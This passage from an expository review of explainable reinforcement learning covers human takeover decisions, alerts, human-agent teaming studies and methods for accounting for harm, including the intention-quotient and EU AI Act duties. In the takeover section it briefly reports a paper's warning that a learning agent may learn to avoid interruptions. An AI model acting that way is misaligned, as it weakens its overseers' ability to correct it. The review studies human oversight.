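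The main experiment, with 160 participants, tested only the predictability score. The agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated motorway, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. Participants watched a briefing of five episodes that had either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of driving scenes, each paused partway through, and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. The researchers analysed only the five pairs that had a correct answer, which was a scene in which the agent was about to drive badly.

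People with the high-scoring briefing did better (p = 0.02, so if the briefings were equally useful, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty). They were also more likely to recognise that the agent needed help in the left lane. The choice of episodes seems to matter. But every group received a briefing, so the low-scoring one may have misled people instead of the high-scoring one helping them. Participants also had to pick one scene from every pair and faced no penalty for doing so, so the experiment couldn't show whether a briefing prevents needless takeovers.

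### When a takeover is worthwhile

Suppose p is the probability of a serious failure if the agent continues, q is the probability if the person takes over, L is the loss from a failure, and c is the cost of taking over. A takeover is worthwhile if

pL > qL + c

or, equivalently, if p − q is greater than c / L. Suppose the can-collecting robot is approaching the stairwell. A fall would cost 100 points, and taking over costs 5 because the supervisor has to leave other work.

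| Situation | Chance of a fall: robot / supervisor | Expected cost of leaving it | Expected cost of taking over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never trained near stairs | 10% / 2% | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Take over |
| Robot has some training near stairs | 5% / 2% | 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Leave it |
| Untrained robot, delayed video | 10% / 6% | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Leave it |
| Untrained robot, too late to steer away | 10% / 10% | 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Leave it |

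A fall is equally bad in all four situations, so knowing the stakes isn't enough to decide whether to take over. In the second row, the supervisor also needs to know about the robot's training. In the last two, the supervisor needs to know how well they would do from that point, which no explanation of the robot's policy can show.

People who take over from an agent may do worse than they expect. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm that was still learning. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and 30.1 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal. The researchers judged the actions by the Q-values of a separately trained agent, and those values may be too low for a sound approach that differs from that agent's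 own. Even so, a supervisor shouldn't assume q is close to zero.

The participants tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress, not when a single action looked bad. This is sensible for a robot that fumbles with an object, but a supervisor who waits for a stall could miss the last chance to stop a robot that is rolling towards a stairwell.

If the agent learns during operation, a takeover also has later effects that the calculation leaves out. A correction may teach the agent something useful. But *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions, and that crediting it with a person's rescue can reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary. People may also take over less often but spend more time on other work, such as demonstrations and audits.

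### A briefing beforehand or an alert in the moment

Menkes and colleagues chose a briefing because a supervisor may be unable to read an explanation and decide immediately. A briefing takes no time during operation, but the supervisor has to remember it and recognise when it applies. Unlike a briefing, an alert can report that a propeller has just broken, but the supervisor needs time to take it in.

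*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of alerts on 400 people without drone training. Participants watched a simulated drone get into difficulty, received a ten-second alert, and then had seven seconds to choose among six responses, such as flying lower or landing. Three of the five groups saw the following versions of the alert.

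| Alert | Correct, all 20 scenarios | Correct, 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted sensor readings | 51.3% | 56.9% |
| Beep, highlighted readings and spoken reason | 57.3% | 67.6% |

The researchers selected the 13 scenarios after inspecting the results, so the smaller improvement across all 20 is the safer estimate. In five of the scenarios they left out, many participants tried to land a damaged drone immediately even though an icon showed that landing was impossible. These participants understood the problem but not how to respond, which a briefing could have taught them. Shortening the spoken reason to phrases such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" did not make people faster or more accurate.

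The participants had no other task and heard the reason before the seven seconds began. Real supervisors may have neither advantage. Gundappa and colleagues cite a driving study in which an explanation given at the same time as the request to take over made people slower to grasp the steering wheel. In another study, a warning sound 20 seconds before the request helped people brake sooner. Such early warnings aren't always possible. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), drivers had 4 to 10 seconds to take over.

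An agent can also wait until something changes before updating its supervisor. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) presents a method that reassesses a robot's confidence in its task when its observations differ from its predictions. Confidence reports seem to help. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes experiments in which supervisors of a simulated delivery robot completed more deliveries when they received such reports, though their trust in the robot rose only slightly.

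A sensible combination would be a briefing on the agent's known weaknesses and how to respond to them, followed by short alerts when one becomes relevant. The briefing has to cover dangers missing from the agent's model. If the model treats an open stairwell as ordinary floor, the robot's observations may match the model's predictions until the robot falls.

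## Coordinating with an agent as a teammate

A teammate works at the same time as the agent and has to keep adjusting to what it does. Unlike a supervisor, who mostly watches and occasionally takes over, a teammate usually cannot take control of the agent. Even an agent that never makes a mistake can be hard to work with if its teammate can't predict what it will do next.

Much of the research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup in a cramped kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both earn the same reward for each soup. If they try to step onto the same tile at once, neither moves.

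Suppose a pot needs one more onion and the agent walks away from it empty-handed. To decide whether to fetch an onion or a dish, the agent's human partner needs to know four things.

| What the partner needs to know | Example | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current subtask | It is fetching the last onion | Both players fetch an onion |
| Its next steps | It will return along the left side of the counter | They block each other in the passage |
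| How firmly it is committed to them | It will bring the onion even if something else comes up | The partner waits for an onion that never arrives |
| What it has inferred about the partner | It expects the partner to fetch a dish | Each leaves the dish to the other |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report focused mainly on military teams, gives a similar list, including goals, the division of work, plans and progress on each task. A breakdown of the agent's Q-values would not directly supply any of this. It could show why the agent prefers the onion to the dish, but the partner can usually plan without knowing that.

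### Three levels of situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The most widely used definition, which Mica Endsley published in 1988, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

| Level | Content for the partner in the kitchen |
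|---|---|
| Perception | The agent's hands are empty, and the pot contains two onions |
| Comprehension | The agent is fetching the third onion and has inferred that the partner will get a dish |
| Projection | The agent will return along the left side, and is unlikely to change its mind on the way |

The current subtask and the inference about the partner therefore belong to comprehension, while the next steps and the commitment belong to projection. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model that divides the levels differently, with the agent's goals and current actions at the first level and its reasoning at the second. Two studies may therefore both report an improvement at "level 2" after showing people quite different information.

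The National Academies' report cites a review that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Endsley's definition of team situation awareness requires only that each member have the awareness they need for their own responsibilities, so a teammate doesn't have to know everything about the agent. Learning more than they need takes attention away from the work.

To measure situation awareness, researchers often pause a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screen and ask participants factual questions about the simulation. Researchers can mark the answers right or wrong, but the interruptions disturb the task. If they also want to measure team performance, they must either leave out the interruptions or accept the disturbance.

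### Building a house with a robot

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, avoided this problem by running two separate experiments in the building game Minecraft. A person had to build a house from 89 parts with help from a simulated robot. The robot gathered wood and stone, made tools and left spare materials in a shared chest, but it could not build. The person could see the robot's view of the world but could not send it messages.

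The robot's policy consisted of small decision trees. One tree inferred whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and another used this inference to choose the robot's next job. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered questions every two minutes. The explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because everyone could already see what both players saw. Status messages improved comprehension, and decision trees improved it more. Only the trees improved projection compared with no explanation. A status message such as "Chop Birch Wood" doesn't show what the robot will do next, whereas a tree's branches show what it would do if the situation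 were different, which some of the projection questions asked about.

These participants only watched. In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house themselves, first alone and then once with each display. Their solo building times split them into 13 novices and 17 experts, though even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Novices finished faster with status messages than with decision trees or no explanation, and decision trees gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. Half of the participants also saw what the robot had inferred about their own activity, and the experts in that half were slower than those who saw only how the robot chose its jobs.

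The decision tree had given people the best awareness when they were watching, but it didn't speed up novices or experts when they had to build a house. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. Participants still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one without an explanation. The split between novices and experts needs confirmation because the researchers made it after looking at the data and both groups were small.

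Paleja and colleagues had also designed the policy by hand and adjusted it in a pilot study to make the robot highly cooperative. Once the robot started a job, it finished it before choosing another. The builder could therefore tell from "Chop Birch Wood" what the robot would be doing until the wood was gone. A policy learned by trial and error might not finish one job before starting another.

### Reading or editing a learned policy

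*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train decision trees to play Overcooked. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees had only two or three possible outcomes, so they were easy to read. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

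Two of the groups played with the same agents, but only one could study the decision tree between rounds. The group that could study the tree scored no better than the other. A third group could edit the tree, for example by changing what the agent did when a pot was full. In the more complex kitchen, this group did better than the one that could only look at the tree. Understanding the agent may not have helped people much when they couldn't change it and had few options of their own. With ten people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from reading the tree.

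Another group played with a neural network that nobody could read, and outscored the people who only looked at a decision tree. The neural network was already the better player in simulations, before any people were involved, so this result doesn't show that hiding a policy helps.

### Announcing subtasks during play

The participants in that study saw the tree only between rounds. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, gave people short messages from a learned policy while they played Overcooked. The policy had two levels. A manager network chose one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker network chose the movements to carry it out. A program could report the subtask faithfully without guessing at the agent's reasons, because the subtask controlled the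 movements.

The manager chose again at every time step, and its choice often changed. In a pilot with eight students, a continuous display of these choices was overwhelming and confusing. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore sent a message only when one of four triggers occurred.

| Trigger | When it occurs | How the message begins |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is in or beside the agent's path | "Excuse me, I want to …" |
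| Critical path | The subtask is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll …" |
| Distance | The agent has moved a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to …" |
| Subtask change | The manager has switched to another subtask | "Now I'll …" |

After each message, the system waited at least six seconds before sending another. Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second sessions. Of these, 14 received no explanations, 14 saw the messages as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice.

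| | No explanation | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The messages brought no significant gain in performance. The two groups that received them scored 11 points less on average than the group that did not, a difference that could well be due to chance. These groups also improved about twice as fast. This difference was not significant either, but Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. If everyone improved at a steady rate, however, these groups started about 18 points behind and were still about 4 points behind in the last session, so they may have improved faster only because the messages had hindered them at the start.

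The clearest result was for bond, one part of the questionnaire on how much people felt they had a working alliance with the agent. People who heard the messages rated bond significantly lower than the text group and the group given no explanation, even after a correction for testing 13 ratings. Those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because "I will do X" sounds like a promise. When a teammate says it, people expect them to do X, or at least to mention a change of plan. The agent's message reported only the manager's choice at that moment, and the manager could choose something else a tenth of a second later. One participant in the text group noticed that, in the last two sessions, the agent often announced one subtask and then did another. Several others in that group didn't notice the messages until the later sessions,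 so broken announcements would have been harder to miss when spoken.

An accurate report of the current subtask can thus be a poor forecast. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 98 per cent chance of keeping its subtask from one step to the next, and that fetching an onion takes 20 steps. The chance that it completes the trip without switching is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so it would abandon about a third of the trips it announced, even though every announcement was true when the agent made it.

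This reading of the lower bond is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because all three groups played with the same changeable policy. Comparing this policy with an agent that kept to its announced subtasks would be more informative. The voice is another possible cause. It came from each participant's web browser and varied in quality, and an unpleasant voice alone might lower the ratings.

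The sample also limits what the performance results can show. With 38 people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the messages may have moderately helped or hurt performance undetected. The audio group had ten members. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Like the Minecraft experts, they may have had little need for status messages.

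### Showing the agent's next moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, found a clear benefit in the same game by showing people what the agent was about to do. Their method works with any agent, including one that has no subtasks to report:

1. The researchers record the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other agents of different skill levels.
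2. A separate network learns from these recordings to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game.
3. While a person plays with the agent, the game displays the predictions as arrows and icons along the agent's expected route.

Eighty-seven people played in five kitchens with two different agents. One group saw the real predictions, another saw random predictions, and a third saw none. Teams with real predictions earned significantly more reward than teams without them in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information, not just from having arrows on the screen. People who saw real predictions also felt better able to tell what the agent intended.

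In the fifth kitchen, the predictions made no significant difference. Most teams there divided the work in an obvious way, with one player filling the pots and the other serving the soup. Their paths hardly crossed, so they had little left to coordinate.

The predictions did not have to be perfect. When the agents played with people, 60 to 87 per cent of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen. Accuracy was usually lower than with artificial partners, probably because people behaved in ways the recordings did not cover.

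The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds. This is enough time to avoid stepping into the agent's way, and arrows that lead towards a pot also suggest what the agent will do there. It is too short to agree on who will fetch the next dish. Wang and colleagues propose that future predictors could also show the agent's current goal.

Several differences might explain why these predictions helped when the subtask messages did not. The predictor forecast what the agent would do, including any subtask changes it could anticipate, while the messages reported only the current subtask. The arrows appeared where people were already looking, and they kept up with the game instead of pausing for six seconds. Wang and colleagues also ran the game at half the speed and had more than twice as many participants. Nobody has compared the two kinds of information under the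 same conditions.

The predictor is a surrogate that imitates the agent but doesn't provide reasons for the agent's actions. A partner who only needs to keep out of the agent's way doesn't need those reasons. But Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with a predictor to mislead people, and a partner who relied on the arrows might then walk into the agent.

### Commitment, timing and form of messages

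Fernandes and Sardinha recommend that the manager commit to a subtask for longer than one time step, so that an announcement reflects an actual plan. This would make the agent easier to work with but could waste effort. If the partner adds the last onion first, an agent committed to fetching one will make a useless trip. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the subtask unless something important changes, and to announce any switch promptly. The six-second wait between messages would delay some of these announcements, since an agent that switched one second after a message could not correct it for another five. Corrections should probably be exempt from the wait.

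An explanation can also show which parts of a plan are uncertain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a study of groups of agents that act without a central controller. People predicted more accurately whether tasks would happen, and which ones, when the explanation included both certain and uncertain features, and they took no longer to answer. But they were answering questions about the agents, not working with them, and a busy teammate might find the extra detail harder to use.

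Some participants also wanted the agent to respond to them. One suggested that "Get out the way" would be more useful than the agent announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. The agent's policy took account of the person's position, but the agent had no model of the person's intentions, so it could not point out a mistake or negotiate who did what. With such a model, the agent could also report what it had inferred about its partner. The Minecraft experts' results suggest it should report these inferences sparingly, perhaps only when the inference seems doubtful or two people's plans conflict.

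Too many messages from an agent can be as unhelpful as too few. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a language model, reports a small study in which 12 people worked with three versions of an agent. In interviews, participants said that the version that sent a message before every physical action disrupted their work, and that the version that never communicated left its intentions unclear.

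*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving fuller information about the agent's reasons and plans before the work starts, and short cues once it is under way. People who know the task well need less detail. This advice comes from a review of earlier research, not a new experiment, but it fits the Minecraft results. A novice might study the robot's decision tree before building and then receive only status messages, while an expert might turn those off too.

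The form of a message affects whether people notice it and what it can tell them. Li and colleagues note that pictures and lights can show exact positions but are easy to overlook in a cluttered scene. Sounds can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, though noise may drown them out and repetition may irritate. Vibrations can prompt one person without disturbing others, but they convey little information. In Overcooked, it would make sense for the agent to draw routes on the kitchen floor and save speech for changes that its partner must not miss.

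An agent can also make its intentions clear without sending messages. Researchers can train it to choose actions that make its goal easier to guess, such as taking a route that leads to only one of two pots. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports experiments in which people inferred the goals of agents trained this way more accurately. However, the clearer route may be longer, so the team could lose some of the time it gains from better coordination.

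### Measuring whether the team works better

An explanation for a teammate should improve what the team achieves. Gyevnar and Towers propose two main measures of teaming: task completion, such as the number of soups served, and inter-agent conflict. Task completion is usually easy to measure, but they point out that a team can complete its task without an explanation.

A high score may not require teamwork. In the Overcooked study with decision trees, Paleja and colleagues programmed two simple agents to play in the more complex kitchen. The agents scored 306 points when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients. The neural network scored about 295 with its training partner, close to the score for working separately. A person could earn a respectable score with such an agent while ignoring the agent and its explanations.

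Counting conflicts measures coordination more directly, but it is harder to do. A program can easily record when both players try to enter the same tile, but whether they duplicated each other's work depends on the situation. If each player fetches an onion, they are in conflict when the pot needs only one, but not when it needs two. There may also be few conflicts because the players worked separately or one of them stood still, rather than because they coordinated well.

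The following invented results show why researchers need both measures, and a group without explanations for each.

| | Soups served | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 12 |
| Arrows for the next moves | 7 | 5 |
| Constant spoken updates | 4 | 4 |

The team has the fewest conflicts with spoken updates, but only because people keep stopping to listen, and it serves two fewer soups than with no explanation. With the arrows, it has seven fewer conflicts and serves one more soup than with no explanation. Without the first row, a researcher could see that the arrows did better than speech, but not that speech did worse than no explanation or how much the arrows helped.

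A before-and-after comparison can't replace a group that gets no explanations, because people get better at working with an agent through practice. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, scores rose over the four sessions even without explanations. If they had tested only text and audio, they could have attributed the whole improvement of about 9 points a session to the messages. Conflicts may also become less frequent as people learn the agent's usual routes.

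The group without explanations must work with the same agent, or a difference in the agents' skill could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Comparing against a group that receives meaningless information, like Wang and colleagues' random arrows, can show whether the content matters. People's ratings are a useful addition to these measures but cannot replace them, since the Minecraft players preferred a robot whose explanations slowed the experts down. Low trust in an agent might still matter in the long run, because someone who has stopped believing its announcements may later ignore a correct one. Four 80-second sessions are probably too short for this to affect the score.

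## Accounting for harm after the event

After an agent harms someone, investigators want to prevent it from happening again, and courts, insurers or the public may want to know who should be held responsible. Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. An account of the collision has to answer five separate questions.

| Question | Possible answer | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
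| What happened? | The car was moving at 4 metres a second when it hit the pedestrian | Sensor data and a log of the car's actions |
| What caused it? | The road was wet, and the car braked late because a parked truck hid the pedestrian | The log, and simulations with a dry road or without the truck |
| Could the car have avoided it? | Braking a second earlier would probably have been enough | A model of the car, the road and the pedestrian |
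| Did its behaviour aim at the collision? | No, it slows down whenever it can see a pedestrian | The policy's choices in many similar situations |
| Who answers for it? | The manufacturer, which tested the car only on dry roads | Contracts, test reports, design decisions and the law |

The answers can support different conclusions. A car might have been unable to avoid a particular collision even though its policy aims to hit pedestrians, and a manufacturer might be held responsible for a collision that neither a person nor the policy aimed to cause.

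### Causes and justifications

A causal explanation describes how an event came about, while a justification gives reasons why an action was acceptable by some standard. "The car kept its speed because the truck hid the pedestrian" is a causal explanation. It helps to justify the car's behaviour only if careful drivers may pass a parked truck at that speed. If they ought to slow down wherever they can't see the whole crossing, the same fact counts against the car.

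*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how people in government, management, law and other fields use the word "accountability". The definitions vary widely, but most describe a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can then impose consequences. One common account divides the process into three phases. The party under scrutiny provides information, the two parties debate it, and the other party reaches a judgment. The party under scrutiny justifies its conduct mainly during the debate. The judgment may lead to punishment, compensation, a correction of the error or a change in procedures.

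Most methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents identify what caused an action. They might show that the car kept driving because that action had the highest Q-value, but not whether it was reasonable to deploy a car with the reward function behind that Q-value.

### What to record

Cranefield and Oren suggest that an agent record, for each decision, the relevant state of the world, the options it considered, its choice and the reasons for it, and the results.

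| Record | What investigators could not tell without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, in the form the policy received them | Whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian, or detected them and drove on |
| The version of the policy and its settings | Whether the policy they are testing is the one that was driving |
| The actions chosen and the movements that followed | Whether the policy chose not to brake, or the brakes failed |
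| Alerts, overrides and takeovers | Whether a person could have stepped in, or made things worse by doing so |

If the policy chooses actions at random with set probabilities, investigators also need the random numbers it used, or they may be unable to reproduce its choice.

Recording everything isn't a complete solution. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent working for several people at once may hold information that some of them want to keep private. They also doubt that anyone can prove that a particular selection of records is the right one, because investigators and designers may disagree about what is relevant.

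### Scope of agency and the intention-quotient

Good records can show what the car did, but not whether its behaviour was aimed at the collision. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure this. It uses "intention" narrowly, to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards.

Their method needs the agent's policy and a model of its environment, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses them to calculate three probabilities of reaching the harmful event from a given state:

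- P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to bring the event about.
- P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to do so.
- P_agent is the probability under the agent's own policy.

Two measures follow from these:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency is the difference the agent's choices could make. The intention-quotient measures where the agent's policy falls within that range. It is 1 if the agent does everything it can to bring the event about, and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid it. The analyst can exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison, such as keeping a car still on an empty road, which might otherwise set the standard for safe driving.

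A trace is the sequence of states that led to the event. Its scope of agency is the average of the scope at each of those states. Its intention-quotient is also an average, but weighted by each state's scope. The following invented trace has two states.

| State | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope of agency | Intention-quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 20 metres before the crossing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
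| Ice, 5 metres before the crossing | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The scope of the trace is (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45. Its intention-quotient is

(0.80 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.79

A plain average of the two quotients would be only 0.49. The weighting gives the car little credit for braking on the ice, when braking could no longer do much.

The analyst then compares both measures with thresholds. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only if the scope is at least 0.5. They count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases they generate counterfactual traces, which are versions of the same events under slightly different conditions, and average the results. They keep adding traces until they can draw a conclusion or reach a preset limit.

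### The pedestrian collision

In the case study, a simulated car drives along a 60-metre street at up to 5 metres a second. It can brake, accelerate or coast. Part of the road is slippery, so braking may have no effect, and a parked truck blocks the view of a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing. The car hits the pedestrian. The comparison covers only policies that don't stop the car unless a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

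The original trace had an intention-quotient of 0.73, so the car's behaviour was fairly close to the most dangerous possible. But its scope of agency was only 0.18. On average over the trace, the car's policy therefore raised the probability of a collision by about 0.13 (0.73 × 0.18) above the minimum. Because the car had so little influence over the outcome, a careful driver and a hostile one would have looked much alike, and the researchers drew no conclusion.

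They then varied the position and slipperiness of the slippery stretch, the pedestrian's caution, and whether the truck was there. Every new trace still had to end in a collision. They added five traces at a time and repeated the whole analysis five times, with these average results:

| Traces analysed | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
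| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, which took about five minutes to analyse, both measures reached their thresholds, though the scope only barely did. The researchers concluded that there was evidence of intentional behaviour towards hitting the pedestrian.

Only one of those 21 collisions actually happened. The additional traces show how the car tends to behave when it has more control, but they don't change how much control it had in the real collision, where the scope is still 0.18. An honest account would therefore report both that the car's policy seems to aim at pedestrians and that a better policy would have reduced the risk only modestly on this occasion.

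Averaging can also hide a decisive moment. If a car had complete control over the outcome at one step in ten and none at the other nine, the scope of the trace would be 0.1, and the method would give no verdict even though a single decision had determined the outcome. Investigators should look at the values for each step as well as the average.

### Three drivers compared

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared three agents in the same scenario. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, describes how each agent was designed.

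| Agent | Design | Traces analysed | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| 2 | Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

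The method puts the agents in the right order, but "not enough evidence" is a misleading label for the second agent. Its quotient had settled at about 0.53 when the analysis reached its limit of 100 traces, so more traces probably wouldn't have changed the result. The thesis suggests a more useful reading of a middling quotient, as a sign of recklessness or negligence. But an agent that chased pedestrians in some conditions and carefully avoided them in others could also get a middling average.

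This demonstrates the method more than it tests it. Cano Córdoba constructed both the original collision and the agents by hand, designing the agents to differ in exactly the respect that the method measures. None of the agents learned its policy by reinforcement learning. Cano Córdoba also acknowledges in the thesis that a proper validation would compare the results with people's own judgments of what the agents intended.

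### Why a high quotient is not a finding of intent

The results depend on how accurate the model of the environment is. Suppose that on a slippery road P_min is 0.50, P_agent is 0.60 and P_max is 0.65. The scope is 0.15, which is too small for the method to give a verdict. Now suppose the model overestimates how well hard braking works and puts P_min at 0.10. If the car never braked hard, P_agent stays the same. The scope rises to 0.55 and the quotient from 0.67 to 0.91, so the method treats an error about the road surface as evidence of intent.

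The harmful event also needs an exact definition. The formula in both the paper and the thesis counts a collision whenever the car is within 5 metres of the pedestrian along the street or across it. Read literally, that includes a car 40 metres along the street from the pedestrian but in line with them. The "or" is probably a misprint for "and", but in a real inquiry such an error could decide the outcome.

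The method also requires a policy defined on the states of the model, which most reinforcement learning agents don't have. An investigator would first have to translate the agent's neural network into that form, at least for the relevant situations, and any error in the translation would carry over into the quotient.

The thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone concerned agree on them beforehand. If the researchers had required a scope of 0.6, the first agent would not have met it with 21 traces. The thesis also suggests adapting the thresholds to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil ones. This seems mistaken, because a quotient of 0.84 means that the policy lies 84 per cent of the way from the safest behaviour to the most dangerous, not that the agent intended the harm with a probability of 84 per cent.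 A higher threshold therefore requires more extreme behaviour, but it doesn't make the evidence more certain.

The method also does not account for what the agent believes. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80. The car speeds up in every 30 km/h zone, so the method could find evidence that it speeds there intentionally, although it is trying to keep to the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault amounts to deliberate speeding, since it happens every time. That is a good reason to take the car off the road but a poor basis for blame, because it could direct investigators to whoever designed the reward function when the fault lies with the supplier of the sign-reading software.

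An agent may also score highly because its real goal happens to require actions similar to those that would cause the harm. A delivery robot that takes the shortest route through a crowd might behave much like one whose goal is to hit people. Telling these cases apart requires traces in which the two goals lead to different actions. The thesis leaves the analysis of agents with several conflicting goals to future work.

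Even a correct finding that a policy aims at collisions would not show that any person wanted one. The developer may have written a poor reward function, or the agent may have learned an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that the law should hold manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when they cause it negligently or by accident. Under such a rule, a mistaken finding of intent could lead a court to punish an oversight as if it were an attack. A low quotient, on the other hand, could make a company seem blameless even if it released a car it knew to be unsafe in the rain.

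The model also has only one decision-maker. It treats the pedestrian, the supervisor and any other agents as part of the environment, so it cannot divide responsibility among them. The quotient is one piece of evidence about behaviour and not a legal finding.

### What European law requires an account to contain

European rules on AI concentrate on keeping records and giving reasons, not on an agent's intentions. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These are systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

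Article 12 of the Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't list the exact data to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises developers to work this out from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether to log an agent's Q-values.

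Logs that record only the machine may also miss people's part in an accident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in oversight. After a collision, such a log might show that the car issued an alert, but not whether anyone was responsible for responding to it.

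Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation under conditions reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An organisation must have taken a decision about the person on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, called the deployer, then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

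This right suits a rejected job applicant much better than an injured pedestrian. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supply. A car's failure to brake is also hard to describe as a decision by the deployer.

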